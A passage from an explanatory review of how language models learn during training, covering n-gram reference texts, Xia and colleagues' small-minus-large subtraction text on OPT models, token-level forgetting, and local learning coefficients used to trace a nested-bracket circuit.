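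Rende and colleagues then trained factored networks on two real data sets, WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple children's stories written by a language model). These networks fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so they can't generate a passage from left to right. To make a clone, the researchers instead started from real passages and rewrote them token by token with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, going through each passage 20 times. The program hides a token, draws a replacement from the network's probabilities, and accepts or rejects it according to how the change affects a score for the whole passage. A clone of TinyStories from a two-layer network includes the words "hungry lion the with not could play the ball to get wet". One from a four-layer network is closer to English, with a boy who "saw a small cat, could not play in the park with flowers pretty".

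Rende and colleagues trained a standard network in the style of BERT, a model that also fills in missing words, on the real WikiText-103 and tested it on the clones. Its loss was similar on all the clones for about the first 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. The loss stopped improving after about 60 epochs on the clones with only low-order interactions, but kept falling on the high-order clone until the end of training.

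One of the high-order clones came from a fully trained BERT-style network. The loss on that clone would probably have kept falling anyway, because a network in training gradually becomes more like a finished network of the same kind. The TinyStories experiment avoids this problem because its 33-token clone came from a factored network. The loss on the three-token clone stopped falling early, and the loss on the nine-token clone stopped falling after about 30,000 steps, but the loss on the 33-token clone kept falling. Rende and colleagues also trained a small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, as most current language models do. Its loss on the low-order clones stopped falling within 500 steps.

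The loss on low-order clones levelled off here, whereas Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text rose. A plateau is weaker evidence of new structure than a rise, because it shows only that what the network learned later didn't help on the clones, not that it did any harm. The clones may also keep more of the original text's structure than they should, because the sampling starts from real passages. Rende and colleagues found similar losses on clones after 20 and 70 rounds of rewriting, but they say they can't rule out leftover correlations.

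Tree-grams, a newer kind of model introduced in *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026), could avoid the sampling problem. They combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a branching structure and generate text from left to right, so each sample is an ordinary draw from the model. One setting controls how many tokens the model can see, and another how much it can learn about them. On TinyStories, tree-grams predicted about as well as any model could from up to roughly eight tokens, far beyond the range of ordinary counts. Das and colleagues have so far used the generated text to choose training settings and to study fine-tuning. Testing a language model's checkpoints on text from a series of tree-grams would show how much of the sequence from one to four tokens continues at longer ranges.

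### The same order on natural sentences

All of these experiments test a model on text unlike anything in its training data, where its behaviour might be unrepresentative. The study of behavioural phases by Michaelov and colleagues is a useful check because it used real sentences. In that study too, the models' predictions matched counts of increasingly long n-grams as training went on.

Transformers learned in the same order as two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which process text quite differently. When all three trained on the same data in the same sequence, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small, with fewer than 170 million parameters, and trained only briefly.

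To separate the influences, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each checkpoint's output from word frequency, five-word probability and similarity in meaning to the context. The weights changed in three phases. At first, the weight on word frequency rose sharply while the weight on five-word probability stayed near zero. Then the weight on frequency fell and the weight on five-word probability rose. Finally, both stabilized. The three predictors explained the most variance, between 86 and 98 per cent, when the weight on word frequency peaked. The share they explained then fell, most of all in the largest models, where it dropped to little more than half.

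Correlations on natural sentences can't show that a model relies on n-gram statistics, because a word that is likely given the last four words is usually likely for other reasons too. Text sampled from an n-gram model lacks those other reasons, so it gives stronger evidence of this reliance. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other, and both give the same order of learning, which is good evidence that the order is real.

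They seem to disagree about the effect of size. On natural sentences, larger models moved further from simple word frequencies than smaller ones did. On n-gram text, larger models did better late in training, which Belrose and colleagues took as a sign that they had kept more of their early knowledge. Both can be true if a large model still has its n-gram knowledge but uses it only when the context fits. In that case, good performance on reference text shows what a model can still do, but is little evidence of how it predicts ordinary text.

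### Why simple patterns might come first

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation based on the amount of data. Two tokens that are close together are strongly related, and the relationship weakens with distance. Suppose that at a distance of *n* tokens its strength is proportional to *n*^(−β), where β is a number that can be measured from the text. A learner that has seen *P* tokens can estimate such relationships only with a random error of about 1/√*P*. It can detect a relationship only if the strength exceeds the error, which means up to a distance of roughly

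*n** ∝ *P*^(1/(2β)).

The usable context therefore grows with the amount of data. If β were 1, for example, using context from twice as far back would take four times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on different amounts of TinyStories and WikiText and measured how well each could predict from a given number of earlier tokens. Once they rescaled the results as the theory requires, the learning curves for different context lengths fell on roughly the same line. This is an order in the amount of data rather than in training time, but the two increase together in a model that reads each text only once, as large language models mostly do.

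The theory explains why models learn short-range patterns first, but not the pauses that Rende and colleagues saw. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) suggests a reason for the pauses, based on transformers trained on sequences that each follow a different n-gram rule. Solutions that use a shorter context than the rule requires are near-stationary points, where the loss is almost flat in every direction. Training adjusts the weights by following the slope of the loss, so it can stall near such a point before moving on.

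Simple statistics may also help a network learn complicated ones. Ricci and colleagues proved that learning from phases alone is extremely slow if all wave amplitudes are equally strong on average. The number of examples needed grows with about the cube of the number of pixels. Natural pictures have a few strong waves and many weak ones, and this unevenness speeds up the learning of phases considerably, even when the amplitudes don't help to tell the classes apart.

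*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, points out that networks may learn frequent patterns first, rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns in real data happen to be ones that low-order statistics describe well. N-gram text can't show whether frequency or simplicity determines the order, because every three-word sequence contains two-word sequences, which are therefore always at least as common. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the training data so that some complicated patterns were more frequent than simple ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that such controlled changes would give the strongest evidence about the effects of data but are usually too expensive at realistic scales.

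### From an order of learning to a particular ability

The evidence for an order of learning is strong, at least for early training and short patterns. It comes from images and text, several architectures, and both simplified and natural data. Knowing the order helps in finding what a model has newly learned, but it is not enough on its own.

Pythia's loss on bigram text rose between about step 256 and step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to use something other than pairs of neighbouring tokens. This could have been three-word phrases, grammatical agreement, the topic of the passage, or all of these. The results on three- and four-token text don't narrow this down much, because the loss on those texts never rose. The rise on bigram text also came too early to reflect most of the abilities that interest evaluators. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models started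 to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the last of the three phases, when n-gram statistics explained less and less of their behaviour.

The order of a pattern is also a poor guide to the kind of ability it involves. To choose "are" over "is" in "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", a model has to connect the verb with "keys", five tokens earlier. An n-gram model needs six-token sequences to do this. Rende's count ignores distance, so the connection could be an interaction between just two tokens. In Cagnetta's theory, distance is what matters, and a model would learn the connection fairly late. A six-word stock phrase is a high-order pattern by both the n-gram count and Rende's, but a model can predict it from memory alone.

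Studies that identify which abilities a model has learned choose those abilities in advance. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examined how models learn to compare things, such as the areas of two countries. In small controlled experiments, models went through a phase of relying on how frequent the names were, which the researchers traced to the very uneven frequencies of names in ordinary text. They then looked for the same phases in OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by putting comparison questions to 26 checkpoints of each model. They had written the questions themselves, so they knew which ability they were measuring.

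Direct tests need a model that can do the task at least some of the time. The smaller OLMo-2 models didn't reliably learn to compare countries, so that study mostly focuses on the largest one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which tracked when skills emerge in several model families, left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. Text from n-gram models gave clear results even for the 14-million-parameter Pythia, which has almost no skills to test.

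## Which texts do small neural models favour and large ones reject?

Xia and colleagues used a small neural network as the reference instead of an n-gram model. Larger language models give higher probability to nearly everything people write, but any model's probabilities must add up to 1, so larger models must give lower probability to some other text. Xia and colleagues wanted to know what that text was.

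Xia and colleagues used OPT models of six sizes: 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. All six share a tokenizer and training data, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them distinct. The researchers also had between 18 and 36 checkpoints of each size, so they could compare a text's perplexity across stages of training as well as across finished models.

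### Corrupted text and wrong answers

Xia and colleagues first tried to construct such texts by hand, and failed. They took film and television subtitles and replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the tokens with random ones, expecting larger models to do worse on the result. Perplexity fell with model size at every level of noise, even when all the tokens were random. Deleting, inserting and repeating tokens gave similar results. They attribute this to larger models' stronger in-context learning, which helps them adapt better to whatever they are reading, including noise.

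The random text must have had some structure for the models to adapt to. If every token in the vocabulary had been equally likely at every position, no model could have averaged a perplexity below the vocabulary size, yet the measured perplexities were much lower. Perhaps the random tokens came from the subtitles, which would have made common words appear more often than rare ones.

Requiring perplexity to rise with model size is also a very demanding test, because a large model might predict scrambled text better than a small one does and still be more affected by the scrambling. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured this effect in Pythia models by shuffling words within windows of five. The shuffling raised the 14-million-parameter model's loss by 0.96 nats more than it raised an n-gram model's, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's by 1.66 nats more. Larger models evidently rely more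 on word order, which the absolute perplexities in Xia's experiment couldn't have shown. This reliance doesn't stop them from learning strange word orders, however, as *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models are better at learning "impossible languages", which researchers make by perturbing natural ones.

Xia and colleagues next tested models on the wrong options from 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Larger models had lower perplexity on these too. This makes sense because a wrong option usually has the right form. For example, one task gives yesterday's date and asks for today's, and all its wrong options are dates in the requested format. A model that has learned the format will have lower perplexity on every option, whether or not it can work out the answer. Over training, the perplexities of right and wrong options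 fell together and separated only near the end.

### Subtracting one model from the other

Xia and colleagues then had two models generate the text jointly. At each step, they took the 125-million-parameter model's probability for every possible next token and subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for the same token. They discarded the negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. With three possible tokens, the calculation might look like this:

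| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Large model | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Small minus large | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| After dropping and rescaling | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Token B never appears, although the small model would produce it 30 per cent of the time. Subtraction favours tokens to which the small model gives a reasonably high probability, because a tiny probability can't leave a large difference. Contrastive decoding, a related technique for improving a model's output, instead compares two models by the ratio of their probabilities.

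The rule exaggerates the disagreement between the models. In this example, the large model's average loss is 0.49 bits higher than the small model's on a token the small model generates by itself, and 1.24 bits higher on a token generated by subtraction.

The rule can also change the text where the models almost agree. Suppose the small model gives "of" a probability of 97 per cent and the large model gives it 99. The small model's probability minus the large model's is negative, so "of" can't be chosen, and the next token has to come from the small model's remaining 3 per cent. Subtraction text is therefore quite different from what the small model would write.

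Xia and colleagues took the first five tokens of real documents and generated 50 more, either greedily (always taking the highest-scoring token) or with nucleus sampling (drawing from only the top few). The main results held when they repeated the experiment with passages of 100 and 500 tokens, although the writing got worse as the passages got longer.

### Perplexity rises with size

Larger models had higher perplexity on the subtraction text. This was guaranteed for the 125-million and 30-billion-parameter models that generated it, because a token survives the subtraction only if the small model gives it more probability than the large one does. But perplexity also rose steadily across the other four sizes, which had no part in the generation, so the difference between the two generating models seems to reflect size rather than something peculiar to that pair. All the models were tested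 on the same passages, so differences in how predictable the text was can't explain the trend.

Perplexity on text from the small model alone rose only modestly with model size. This result is more relevant to testing a strong model on a weaker model's text, because ordinary samples show what the small model has learned, while subtraction selects the places where it differs most from one particular larger model. But these were greedy or nucleus samples, so the guarantee that no model can predict the small model's text better than the small model itself doesn't apply. The small model's greedy text also tends to get stuck in loops, and one passage repeats a sentence about being "in the middle of a long day of work" until it runs out of space. Any competent model can predict the fourth repetition of a sentence, which may have hidden some of the difference between sizes. Sampling from the small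 model's full probabilities would have given a cleaner test.

Xia and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the OPT-generated texts under GPT-Neo, a family of models from EleutherAI, and found a similar trend. They take this as evidence that the result isn't an artefact of one family's design or data. The similar trend makes an accident of OPT's training less likely, but the two families' training data were not independent. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) report in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that both families learned from the Pile.

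Mireshghallah and colleagues provide some further support. They gave 15 models the first 20 tokens of human-written passages to continue, and scored the continuations with 23 models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The scoring models generally gave lower likelihood to text from smaller models than to text from models of their own size or larger. This may be because small models' text is harder for any model to predict. Unlike Xia's comparison, which keeps the text fixed, theirs varies both the text and the model.

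As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the subtraction experiment on newer model families, so the result rests on OPT and GPT-Neo, which are far weaker than current models. It seems to be unknown whether the result would hold between, say, two recent models that both write fluently for thousands of words.

### What the texts are like

Xia and colleagues describe the subtraction text as grammatical but implausible, with "hallucinations", or content with no basis in reality. In one passage, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. In another, Lisbeth Salander, the dark-haired computer hacker of Stieg Larsson's novels, becomes a blonde beauty called Lisba who has just discovered a new way to get her hair done.

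The description is based on reading, and the published examples cover only three prompts, each continued once greedily and once with nucleus sampling. Some of these examples don't fit the description. One nucleus passage contains the phrase "I was able fix my old", and another is barely a sentence. The greedy passages are cleaner, but always taking the highest-scoring token would tend to avoid grammatical slips anyway.

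The paper's main example of a semantic mistake is more troublesome. Given the opening "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", the subtraction produced "that great", where the sense requires something negative. Xia and colleagues present this as the kind of thing a small model favours, but the small model alone produced "that bad" under both greedy and nucleus sampling. It had evidently linked the ending to "Fortunately" six words earlier. Presumably the large model gave "bad" an even higher probability, so the subtraction removed the correct word and left an incorrect one to which the small model gave a lower probability. The example shows that the two models differ in confidence, which is a much weaker finding than that the small model lacks the ability.

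### Learning the distribution and then leaving it

The checkpoints show that, on subtraction text, the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter model fell during training while that of the larger models rose. The perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell at first and then rose. Xia and colleagues conclude that all the models first learn to predict this kind of text, and that the larger ones later get worse at predicting it while the smallest does not.

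This resembles the fall and rise in Pythia's loss on bigram text, and it would make sense if larger models learn the same things as small ones and then something more. But only the 1.3-billion-parameter model clearly shows both stages. The larger models may have passed through the first stage before their first checkpoint, which for the 30-billion-parameter model comes after 2,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, or 8 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so by then this model had used about six times as much computation as the smallest model used in its whole training run. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had used only about 7 per cent of the smallest model's total at its first checkpoint, which could be why its early improvement is visible.

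The choice of text also exaggerates the curves for the 125-million and 30-billion models. The subtraction used the finished versions of these two models, so it picked tokens that the smaller one happened to rate high and the larger one low. Earlier checkpoints would differ less on the same tokens even if the models had only drifted at random. The curves for the other sizes don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that larger models assign the text lower probability as they train.

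### Single tokens in natural text

Xia and colleagues also looked for this kind of divergence in natural text, without any reference text at all. They took the first 2,048 tokens of each of 50 books and followed the perplexity of about 102,000 individual tokens across checkpoints. To each token's perplexities they fitted a straight line, starting from some point in training, and sorted the tokens into three groups:

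- **Stagnated** tokens had no clear trend and began and ended within 5 per cent of their average perplexity.
- **Falling** tokens had a statistically significant downward slope, so the model was still learning them.
- **Rising** tokens had a significant upward slope, which Xia and colleagues call forgetting.

These criteria covered only about 60 per cent of tokens. The rest fluctuated too much to classify.

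Stagnated tokens, those on which a model had stopped improving, were mostly punctuation, determiners, prepositions and the later parts of words already begun. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training had also stagnated in larger models, but smaller models were often still improving on tokens that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model. Larger models had therefore finished learning roughly everything the smaller ones had, and more.

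The rising tokens are more interesting, because they are real text that the models got worse at predicting while improving overall. On tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the perplexity of larger models rose and then fell. One explanation is that a new ability causes errors at first and works properly later. If so, researchers could find new abilities easily by looking for rising tokens, without a second model. But Xia and colleagues couldn't find anything these tokens had in common, though they checked parts of speech and positions in the text.

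The rises are unlikely to be noise. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that sudden increases and decreases in the loss on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent across five training runs. The rises also occur outside OPT. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a model with about 1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages, and found that the loss rose on 12 per cent of tokens, fell on 26 per cent, stayed low on 51 per cent and stayed high on 11 per cent. However, some forgetting is to be expected when a general model moves to a specialised subject.

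A token's loss can rise without the model having learned a new ability. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes "zero-sum learning", in which the weight changes that would help with some examples conflict with those that would help with others, so improving one group makes another worse. An evaluator who saw a token's loss rise would need to rule this out.

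A straight line may also be a poor description of how a model learns a token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. The average over all tokens looked smooth because the drops came at different times. Xia and colleagues reported no abrupt changes in what they examined, but their method would label both a sudden drop and a gradual decline as "falling". The timing of the drop is much more useful than the slope for working out when a model gained a new ability.

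Xia and colleagues plotted token perplexities against each model's overall perplexity on natural text, rather than against computation, and found that the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training and a large model early in training made similar predictions if their overall perplexity was the same. From this and other results, they conclude that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* supports this within one model family. The order in which Pythia models learned roughly 100 tasks correlated at 0.87 between the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, and at 0.75 between the 410-million and 12-billion ones. A second analysis gave 0.72 and 0.52. However, the correlation was only 0.09 between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, so a shared order seems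 to depend on shared training.

The subtraction text was an exception to the overlap, because models with the same overall perplexity had different perplexities on it depending on their size. The text therefore measures something that overall perplexity doesn't, though it isn't clear what.

### Does scale mainly add knowledge other than language?

Xia and colleagues infer from the subtraction text that small models are already very good at language, and that "learning at scale primarily focuses on acquiring other types of knowledge". If they are right, an evaluator comparing a large model with a small one should expect most of the new abilities to involve facts and reasoning.

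The texts are weak support for this. There are few examples, and the subtraction rule makes differences in grammar hard to see. Both models give most ungrammatical words very low probability, so the difference between them is tiny and the rule rarely selects those words. These low probabilities are decent evidence that the small model knows basic grammar, but they don't show whether the large model knows more of it, especially about constructions that seldom come up in 50 tokens. It also isn't obvious that mistakes like "that great" concern knowledge of the world. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that larger models may make better use of long contexts, which is arguably a linguistic skill.

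Direct tests partly support the inference. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. The models' scores for linguistic competence, which covered grammar, word senses and sentence meaning, rose with the logarithm of model size, but scores for factual recall rose about twice as steeply. Size explained about 80 per cent of the variation in factual recall and about half of the variation in linguistic competence.

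Models also learn grammar early. In *Reading Without a Reader*, the grammar scores of Pythia models levelled off at smaller sizes than their scores on tasks such as physical common sense. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar order during the training of OLMo 2. The model scored above 80 per cent on BLiMP, a standard grammar test, within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about people's false beliefs.

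An average grammar score can hide large gains, however. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence higher probability. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports an overall score of 80 per cent for a 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 model and only 84 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which is about 500 times as large. But the score rose from 34 to 58 per cent on one type of sentence combining "there" with a quantifier such as "all" or "every", and from 44 to 64 per cent on a construction involving "only" and words like "ever".

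Even these gains may have little to do with size. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and replaced 1 per cent of the data with text containing examples of a chosen construction. Its score on a construction involving reflexive pronouns rose from 37 to 79 per cent, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 50 per cent. A small model may therefore fail on a rare construction only because it has seen too few examples.

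## Can a weaker model's text locate a new ability inside the network?

The experiments so far measured behaviour, so they can show that a model has moved beyond its reference but not which parts of the network changed. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the research group Timaeus, made the main attempt to find those parts using a weaker model. They found a small circuit that helps to close nested brackets. The weaker model provided a useful clue about attention heads that were losing old patterns, but they needed other methods to work out what those heads had started to do.

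### How tightly the data constrain a head

The target model was a transformer with two layers, eight attention heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. It had no MLPs, the other main building block of ordinary transformers. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which mathematically studies models in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

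Let V(*t*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *t* of the current loss. As *t* gets smaller, V(*t*) shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Equivalently, for very small *t*,

λ = −log₂ [V(*t*/2) / V(*t*)],

so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the optimum.

Suppose a model has a single weight *u* and its loss is *u*². The loss is at most *t* when *u* is between −√*t* and √*t*. Halving *t* shortens this range by a factor of √2, so λ is ½. With two such independent weights, λ is 1. But if the loss is (*u* − *v*)², changing both weights equally doesn't change the loss, so λ is ½ again. Weights that the data leave free add nothing to λ, so it depends on the number of constrained directions rather than the number of weights.

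Nobody can measure such volumes directly in thousands of dimensions, so Wang and colleagues used an estimate:

λ̂ = *n*β · [average of ℓ(*w*) − ℓ(*w*\*)].

Here *w*\* is the current set of weights, ℓ is the loss on a sample of text, and *n*β is a constant, which they set to 30. The average runs over random settings *w*, drawn with probability proportional to

exp[ −*n*β ℓ(*w*) − (γ/2) ‖*w* − *w*\*‖² ].

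The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second, with γ set to 200, keeps them close to the current weights. To draw the settings, a program starts from *w*\* and takes small training steps with random noise added, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The researchers ran it four times and took 200 draws from each run. The estimate is high if the loss rises a lot as the weights move away from *w*\*.

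They refined this estimate by letting only one head's weights vary, which gives a coefficient for that head, and by measuring the loss on whatever data they chose. They interpret the result as the amount of information the head holds about the patterns in those data.

Computer code, which repeats itself more than ordinary prose, provided a test of this interpretation. As predicted, heads that complete repeated sequences had higher coefficients on code than on the general training text, and heads that had memorised phrases uncommon in code had lower ones. Two of the sequence-completing heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablating that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. Changing the data can therefore reveal something real about a head's function, at least when the change is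 between kinds of natural text.

### A one-layer model as the standard

By the end of training, the sixteen heads fell into four types. Two previous-token heads attended mainly to the previous token, and one current-token head mainly to the current one. Two induction heads completed repeated sequences, so after one mention of Inspector Wexford, they would help predict "Wexford" the next time "Inspector" appeared. Wang and colleagues called the other eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "keep … safe". Five of these eleven were in the first layer and six in the second.

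An earlier study of the same model divided its training into five stages: it learned bigrams, then multigrams, then developed previous-token heads, then induction heads, and finally settled down. Until around the third stage, which ran from about step 6,500 to step 8,500 of 50,000, the model behaved much like one with a single layer. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if heads in different layers had begun to cooperate on complicated multigrams, they probably began around then. This cooperation might also have displaced simpler multigrams that the heads already knew. The researchers therefore used the one-layer model to test a specific hypothesis, whereas an evaluator would be searching for abilities without knowing what they might find.

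They trained the one-layer model in the same way as the target. The one-layer model generated no text, and the loss was the average KL divergence from that model's next-token probabilities to the target's. The appendix describing the procedure doesn't explicitly specify the source of the contexts, but it uses the same notation as the ordinary loss, where the contexts are passages of training data.

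The learning coefficient would have been the same if tokens had been drawn from the one-layer model's probabilities instead of using the full list. Drawing tokens would, on average, only have added the one-layer model's entropy to the loss, and that entropy doesn't depend on the target's weights.

Using natural contexts mattered because they contain the nested brackets and repeated names that some heads handle. If the one-layer model had written whole passages, well-formed nested brackets would probably have been rare, and a head that closes them would have had few to close. Because the contexts were natural, the experiment compares two models' predictions on natural text, treating the weaker model's as correct. It can't show how a strong model behaves when it reads a weak model's writing.

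### Which heads changed

Wang and colleagues found that early in training, the heads' coefficients were similar on natural text and on the one-layer model's predictions. The coefficients on the two kinds of text began to differ around the third stage. On the one-layer model's predictions, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall while those of the second-layer heads were still rising. The second-layer coefficients began to fall only in the fifth stage, when the multigram heads' coefficients fell much less.

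Wang and colleagues took the separation to mean that all the heads were coming to hold relatively less information about the simple multigrams a one-layer model can predict. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads had some of the largest relative decreases, which was easy to explain because they had all helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and had other functions by the end of training. It was more surprising that the first-layer multigram heads were in the same group, because ablation showed that they were mainly involved in predicting multigrams throughout training.

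If this group included every head of the types the researchers mention, it contained ten of the model's sixteen heads, all except the six second-layer multigram heads. The first-layer multigram heads stood out because the researchers already knew what each head did, and a decrease didn't fit the function of these heads. The coefficients alone didn't distinguish them from the rest of the group. The researchers had worked out each head's function by ablating it and examining the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most.

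The comparison also did little to identify head 1:5, which turned out to close the brackets. This head is one of the second-layer multigram heads, the group whose coefficients fell least, so an evaluator who examined only the few heads with the largest decreases would probably have missed it.

### From a falling coefficient to a bracket circuit

Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its average, and looked at which predictions got worse. Ablating head 1:5 mostly affected closing brackets and quotation marks, and an automatic classifier attributed 98 per cent of the worst-affected tokens to patterns of this kind. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7, a multigram head in the first layer, damaged the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". At the end of training, it instead damaged many of the same predictions as ablating head 1:5. This suggested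 that head 0:7 had stopped making simple predictions of its own and begun to pass information to head 1:5.

Other patterns also moved from the first layer to the second. At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 had taken this over, and head 0:0 predicted "ago" only when it completed a word such as "Santiago".

To test whether the layers worked together, the researchers used path patching, which measures one component's influence on another while leaving its other effects alone. They first ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated and saved the output of head 1:5. Then they ran the intact model on the same text, but replaced that head's output with the saved one. Any rise in loss in the second run had to come from head 1:5 missing information it normally receives from the first-layer heads.

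They did this on artificial sentences containing brackets. When one pair of brackets was inside another, the substitution raised the loss, starting at about the time they had predicted. When the brackets weren't nested, the substitution made predictions worse during the fourth stage but had only a small effect by the end of training. It makes sense that nesting would matter, because in "(see the note (on page 4) below", a head that only detects earlier opening brackets finds two, and it needs further information to determine that one is already closed.

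A third check used only the model's weights. Each head writes its output into a shared set of numbers that later heads read. A composition score measures how well the directions in which one head writes match those in which another reads. If *W* is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and *R* is the one through which the later head reads, the score is

‖*RW*‖ / ( ‖*R*‖ · ‖*W*‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during the second stage and rose again during the fourth. At the same time, the scores between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads fell.

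Wang and colleagues call this cooperation between the two layers the multigram circuit. They believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The evidence for it is good because the three checks work in quite different ways, and the timing of two of them agrees with the hypothesis. But the one-layer comparison showed only that some heads were losing simple patterns. From this, the researchers inferred that those heads might have acquired a new function, which they then identified with tools that don't need a weaker model.

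It is also unclear how much the comparison added to the tools that followed, since ablation alone would have shown that heads 0:7 and 1:5 affect the same predictions. The researchers ablated heads and measured loss on natural text and on their artificial sentences, but they don't report ablating heads and measuring the loss against the one-layer model. That two-by-two comparison, described earlier, might have shown directly which heads use structure that the one-layer model lacks.

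### How reliable are the estimates?

Wang and colleagues give two main limits. First, the estimate assumes that the current weights are at a local minimum of the loss, where any small change makes the loss worse, and this is unlikely in the middle of training. Second, no one knows the true coefficients of a transformer. The researchers believe that heads with higher estimates have higher coefficients, but they can't vouch for the values themselves.

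The first limit is particularly serious for the one-layer comparison. Training moves the target's weights towards a minimum of its loss on natural text. Once the target has learned things the one-layer model hasn't, we can't expect those weights to also minimise its divergence from the one-layer model, so some small changes to them will reduce that divergence.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive a formula for how the estimate changes when a component's weights are away from the minimum of the loss. Suppose a component has one weight, currently at 0, and its loss is ½(*u* − *b*)², so that the minimum is at *b*. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the estimate is about 0.065 − 3.66*b*². The loss has the same shape whatever the value of *b*, but the estimate falls as the weight gets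 further from the minimum, from 0.065 when *b* is 0 to 0.029 when *b* is 0.1 and −0.081 when *b* is 0.2.

A falling coefficient could therefore mean that the head holds less information about simple multigrams, as Wang and colleagues suppose, or that it holds just as much and also makes new predictions that conflict with the one-layer model's. The second possibility would interest an evaluator more, but an evaluator can't distinguish the two using the coefficient. The changes in what head 0:7 and other heads predicted are independent evidence that some forgetting occurred.

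In this example, the estimate is only 0.065, while the true coefficient at the minimum is ½. The gap arises because the term that keeps the draws close to the current weights dominates when the loss is this shallow. If the curve were a hundred times as steep, the estimate would be 0.47. In practice, the estimate depends on how steep the constrained directions are as well as how many there are.

Ji and colleagues also tested the general approach on a much larger model, the one-billion-parameter Pythia. They first used interventions to identify 26 components that help it match brackets. They then estimated coefficients for all 144 of the model's heads and MLPs, and compared the ranking by coefficient with the ranking by the effect of ablating each one. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the researchers hadn't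 identified a circuit for natural text. The low correlation weakens the case for using the coefficient to find important components in a large model, because evaluators would want to use it on natural text.

Ji and colleagues had a more basic objection to the usual sampling method. In this model, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the original network. A term that held the weights close enough to their original values to prevent this almost entirely determined the result. They had to restrict the samples explicitly to weights that preserved the predictions. It is unclear whether the same problem affected the 3-million-parameter model.

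Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random starting points, and most of the heads developed in similar ways. Some runs lacked the third stage as the original study defined it, but the multigram heads' coefficients on natural text always began to fall after the second stage. The researchers don't report repeating the one-layer comparison on these models, so the central result comes from a single training run.

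### Finding the old ability instead

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, took the opposite approach and looked for the smallest part of a strong model that could reproduce a weak model's predictions on its own. The weak model was a bigram model, and the strong ones were Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters.

They kept every weight of the strong model fixed and gave each one a switch that could take any value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They then trained the switches to minimise

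(cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities and the remaining network's predictions) + *c* × (share of weights kept).

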